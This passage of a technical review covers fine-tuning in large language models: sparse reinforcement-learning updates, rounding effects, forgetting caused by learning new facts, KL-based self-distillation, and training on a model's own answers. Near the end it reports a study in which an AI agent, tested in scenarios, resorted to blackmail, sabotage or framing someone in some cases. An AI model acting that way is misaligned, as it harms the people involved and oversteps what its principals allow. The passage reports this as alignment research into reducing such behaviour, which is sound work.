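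Reinforcement learning updates are sparse, but they have more than 99% of the maximum rank. Similarly, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its weights, yet the change has the full rank of 1,000. LoRA is closer to adding the same number to every weight, which alters all of them with a change of rank 1. In Erol and colleagues' LLaMA runs, LoRA changed about 1.34 billion weights, practically every weight in the attention matrices it was applied to.

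How many weights stay unchanged depends largely on the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers that the model had generated itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers left only about 7% unchanged when it used unfamiliar text. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a model needs little change to learn from answers it was already likely to give.

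The supervised results conflict with those of Erol and colleagues, who found that most weights stayed the same. Their stricter threshold can't explain the conflict, because it counts smaller changes and should have made more weights appear to change. Differences in learning rate, training data and number format are more likely causes.

These models usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, a single step is usually about 20 times too small to change the stored weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity of weight updates mainly to this rounding, since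 the gradients are dense. Small steps can still add up if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing bias in which weights change more visible. In its experiments, reinforcement learning changed fewer of the "principal" weights, those that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions, than expected by chance. The effect was stronger when the smallest weights were left out. But larger weights also need larger updates, or rounding leaves them unchanged, so this comparison doesn't show whether the existing bias or rounding is responsible. Rounding may also be why layer-normalization weights almost never changed, since they are often near 1, where neighbouring values are at least 0.004 apart.

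The same problem affects the claim that reinforcement learning selects a particular subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But both runs started from the same pretrained weights, and the size of those weights helps determine which changes survive rounding. Much of the overlap between BERT's winning tickets also came from the size of the pretrained weights.

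Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a model by updating only the weights that had changed in an earlier run. It scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8% when all weights could change, and its weights were almost identical to those of the fully trained model. They compare this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, but the similarity is limited because finding a ticket means deleting all the other weights, while here the other weights stay in place and the model still uses them.

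The earlier findings therefore predicted LoRA's success, but they only resemble what was later found about the sparse updates of reinforcement learning. Erol and colleagues cite BitFit and Aghajanyan's work on intrinsic dimension, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite LoRA and the original lottery ticket paper. Neither kind of small update guarantees a small change in behaviour, since a few neurons were enough to hide one ability behind another in Jain and colleagues' counting model.

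## How well distortion findings predicted forgetting in large language models

Researchers who fine-tune a large language model usually keep its pretrained output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They can keep it because answering questions needs the same kind of output as pretraining. The lower bound on out-of-distribution error in Kumar and colleagues' 2022 theorem relies on a randomly initialized output layer, so it guarantees little or nothing when the pretrained layer is kept.

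Part of the argument still applies when the output layer isn't random. In Tomihari and Sato's analysis, features change in proportion to the error on the training data, and even a model with a good output layer makes errors when that data contains answers it wouldn't give. One would therefore still expect fine-tuning to weaken abilities that the training data doesn't cover, to do less harm if the network stays close to its pretrained state, and to change activations most for inputs like the training data.

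### New facts that damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested what happens to a model's knowledge when it learns new facts. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, simple questions such as which country a place is in, repeating each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts.

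Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points. The loss therefore came from learning the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

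The damage was greater for facts that the model had answered correctly with only some of the prompts. Accuracy on those fell from about 64% to 43% with the unknown facts in the training set, but only to about 60% without them. Accuracy on facts that the model knew very weakly fell more when it trained on known facts alone, from about 16% to 5%, than when the training set also included unknown facts, which left it at about 14%. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may sometimes disrupt recall but leave the knowledge in place, as it did with the counting ability in Jain and colleagues' small model.

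### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

The loss has at least three possible causes. The model may run out of capacity, it may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, or the new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish these causes, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

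The model learned all the invented facts, both for the name-like places and for the codes. With a million of them, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the codes. Limited capacity can't explain this, because the codes would use it up too. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made almost no difference, so the damage depends on the place name and not on the answer.

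Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in a name-like place name with pieces of code. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. The middle column gives the average cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between the activations for the invented names and those for real cities.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
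| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links each name's activations $k$ to an output direction $u$ for its answer. A training step on a new fact with answer $a$ then changes an old name's score for any country $y$ by about

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

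where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor is the overlap between the two names. If it is zero, the old fact doesn't change.

For example, suppose the memory holds only one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and Milan's score for Italy is 1 higher than its score for Greece. All activations have length 1. The model must now learn that Bergadena is in Greece, by a lead of 1. If the two names have a similarity of 0.71, Bergadena starts with a lead of 0.71 for Italy, so training has to shift its lead by 1.71. This also shifts Milan's lead toward Greece by 0.71 × 1.71 = 1.21, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the similarity is 0.45, Milan's lead shifts by 0.45 × 1.45 = 0.65, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

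In the 2022 theory, too, a training step changes features only for inputs that overlap with the training data, but the harm falls on different inputs. With a random head, performance suffers on inputs whose features don't change, because the head has adapted to features that did. With a good head, those inputs are unharmed, and performance suffers where features change. Anyone who applied the 2022 theory unchanged would have expected the codes to be at least as harmful as the names.

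The interference account predicts the order of the four conditions but not the size of the losses. The codes did little harm even though a similarity of 0.45 is well above zero, probably because all these activations share a large common component. A version of the second explanation is also still possible, in which the model learns to guess about anything that looks like an unfamiliar place name and treats codes as a different kind of question.

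### Features that merge

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) traces forgetting to interference between features instead of facts. A language model has far more features than a layer has activations, so its feature directions must overlap slightly. Pretraining text is so varied that any two features are rarely active together, and the overlap does little harm. Narrow fine-tuning data repeatedly activates the same few features together. According to the theory, the network then reduces the harm by merging them.

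Suppose that features $f_a$ and $f_b$ are at right angles and merge into the single direction $(f_a + f_b)/\sqrt2$. On an ordinary input that contains only $f_a$, the network now represents

$$\tfrac12 (f_a + f_b),$$

which is half the true signal and an equally strong false one. If the false signal raises a wrong token's score above the right one's, the model makes a mistake.

This would be distortion in a strong sense, because a merged feature is a new feature, not a stronger or weaker version of an old one. But Hang Chen and colleagues derive the merging from assumptions and don't measure it in their main experiments, which count how often a wrong token overtakes the right one on general text. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, they found 2.3 million new reversals with ordinary training and 1.5 million with AEGIS, a loss they designed to limit changes in the right token's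 lead over every other token. Because AEGIS penalizes these reversals directly, the drop shows that the penalty works, but not that merged features caused the reversals.

AEGIS also had higher average accuracy than ordinary training across 44 general benchmarks, at 68.3% against 66.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 42.9% against 39.1% with Mistral-7B. Both methods mixed general data into the training set. The main results don't include the original models' scores, so they rank the methods but don't show how much any of the models forgot.

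### Penalties on outputs and penalties on weights

L2-SP and EWC limit how far the weights move. One can instead limit how far the outputs move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs for the input $x$. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the fine-tuned model nearly rules out something that the starting model considered likely.

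Kaplan and colleagues used it in a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

leaving aside a temperature that sharpens both distributions. The table compares this with weight penalties and with freezing, each at its best setting.

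| Method | Held-out old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Decay towards an early copy of the weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the feedforward layers | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting, while the weight penalties prevented little. A stronger EWC penalty raised the score on old facts to 86.9% but reduced the score on new ones to 44.4%. The comparison was fair to EWC because its Fisher values came from the same kinds of facts as those tested.

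The output penalty needs to cover only a small part of the output. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting of old facts from about 10 points to 3, as much as the full penalty did. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at 10 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from preserving the ranking of plausible answers, which a weight penalty can't target specifically.

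Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. That suits a developer who wants to teach a format or a style. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions, final accuracy on known facts was below its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 facts, so the last two are practically equal. Kaplan and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of freezing. They write in one appendix that training the whole attention block is safe, and in another that training is safe only when limited to one of the block's matrices.

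Hang Chen and colleagues object that a KL penalty holds back the new task along with the forgetting. If the training answer is $y^*$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the pulls of the two terms balance at

$$\pi^* = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,e_{y^*} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,\pi_0,$$

where $e_{y^*}$ puts all the probability on $y^*$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that the starting model thought impossible ends up at 50%.

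At $\lambda = 1$, a model that samples its answers will give the new answer only half the time. But if it always gives its most likely answer, 50% is enough, since all the other answers share the remaining half. This probably explains how self-distillation with $\lambda = 1$ still taught the model 93.4% of the new facts. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the new answer gets only 40%, and an old answer the model was confident in can keep more than that. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model learned new facts much more slowly at $\lambda = 1.5$, although the temperature they used makes the match to this formula approximate.

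### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from other sources with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

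To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers trained a small network to tell whether a digit is even or odd. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so many solutions are equally good. They first trained the network on this task and on pictures of clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tested it on the clothes. Over hundreds of runs, the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of weight change explained 58%, and how far the activations moved explained 55%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

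The digit task shows why equally accurate models can differ. Suppose a network starts with 30% probability on each of two correct labels and 40% on a wrong one. Two fine-tuned versions each put a combined 99% on the correct labels. One splits this evenly, and its KL divergence from the start is 1.18. The other puts 98% on one correct label, and its divergence is 2.14. Supervised training on one arbitrary correct label produces the second kind of solution. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first, because it strengthens whichever correct answers the network already gives.

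Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the divergence in the opposite direction best predicted forgetting. The mismatch matters little in the digit network, where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

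Two further tests make it unlikely that the benefit is specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved like full reinforcement learning. Sparse updates aren't the reason either, because when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights in a more precise number format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

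In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Training on correct answers that the original model had generated before fine-tuning still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models on instruction following. A KL penalty can therefore help supervised training a lot without being what protects a model in reinforcement learning.

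Howard Chen and colleagues ran a simple simulation that represented the model as a probability distribution that had to cover an old peak and a new one. With a single bell curve, imitating examples of the new peak lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old one, and training on the model's own samples lost 0.70. With two bell curves, imitation lost 0.12, while training on the model's own samples left the old peak largely intact. The advantage of training on the model's own samples therefore depends on the model having a separate part that can move to the new task, much as Boursier and Flammarion's network needed a spare neuron.

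*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a reason why training on correct examples from another source can harm a model. In a simple linear model, fitting the style of the examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers, even if every example is correct. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following in models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

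These findings don't identify what breaks inside the model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original function than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, though it learned the new task more slowly. The paper also notes that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a large change on the new task harms old ones. Interference between overlapping activations is the most developed explanation, but so far the direct evidence for it concerns only facts.

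### Do inputs like the training data change most?

Merchant et al. and Kumar et al. found that fine-tuning usually changed activations more for inputs that resembled the training data, but both had to compare different sets of inputs.

Kaplan and colleagues' invented places allow a cleaner test, because the test inputs stay the same and only the training data changes. The researchers measured how far the activations for real places moved in a middle layer, as one minus the cosine similarity. This distance rose to about 5% in the first pass, whatever the training data. It then stayed there with training on random codes but rose to about 11% with training on name-like places. So the activations change more for inputs that resemble the training data.

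Fine-tuning can also greatly change a model's features for inputs unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared fine-tuned and original models on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They don't give a matching score for text from the new task, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it does make it unsafe to assume that features for distant inputs change little.

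Something similar appears in the behaviour of models after alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an autonomous agent that could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

Training it first on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on answers that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to 3%, and nearly three times as much such data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

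Training on advice worked better. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises them, without having tools or facing any temptation itself. This data improved the test score just as much with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also misbehaved least overall in the audit.

As in the older results, the test-like training helped on inputs like the training data and not elsewhere. This similarity in behaviour doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure how the activations changed, and they say they lack a full explanation for several of their results. The outcomes also differed, since the audit results failed to improve, whereas the OOD accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' networks fell below what the frozen features could achieve.

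The success of the advice data is harder to explain under the older view. If fine-tuning mainly changed how a model handles inputs like the training data, chats about other people's dilemmas should have done little to improve the behaviour of an agent with tools. The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the scenario. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Earlier training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had previously trained on documents describing different principles.

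Measuring how far the activations move on the blackmail test and the audits after each kind of training would show whether the similarity extends to the model's internals.

### Which predictions held

Supervised fine-tuning weakened abilities outside the training data, as the earlier studies of feature distortion suggested it would. Reinforcement learning mostly didn't, but those studies hadn't considered it.

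The 2022 explanation, that a randomly initialized head causes fine-tuning to distort pretrained features, doesn't apply to large language models, which forget even without a random head. In the cases researchers have traced most closely, the models lose facts that overlap with the new ones. Training the head first can't prevent this, because the output layer is already trained.

Large language models forget less during fine-tuning when their outputs stay close to those of the pretrained model. Distance between weights predicts forgetting poorly, as it did in BERT and image networks.

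The one clean test, which used place names, supported the finding that activations change most for inputs similar to the training data. From this finding, one could have predicted that alignment training on test-like data would generalize poorly, but not that training on the advice data would generalize well.
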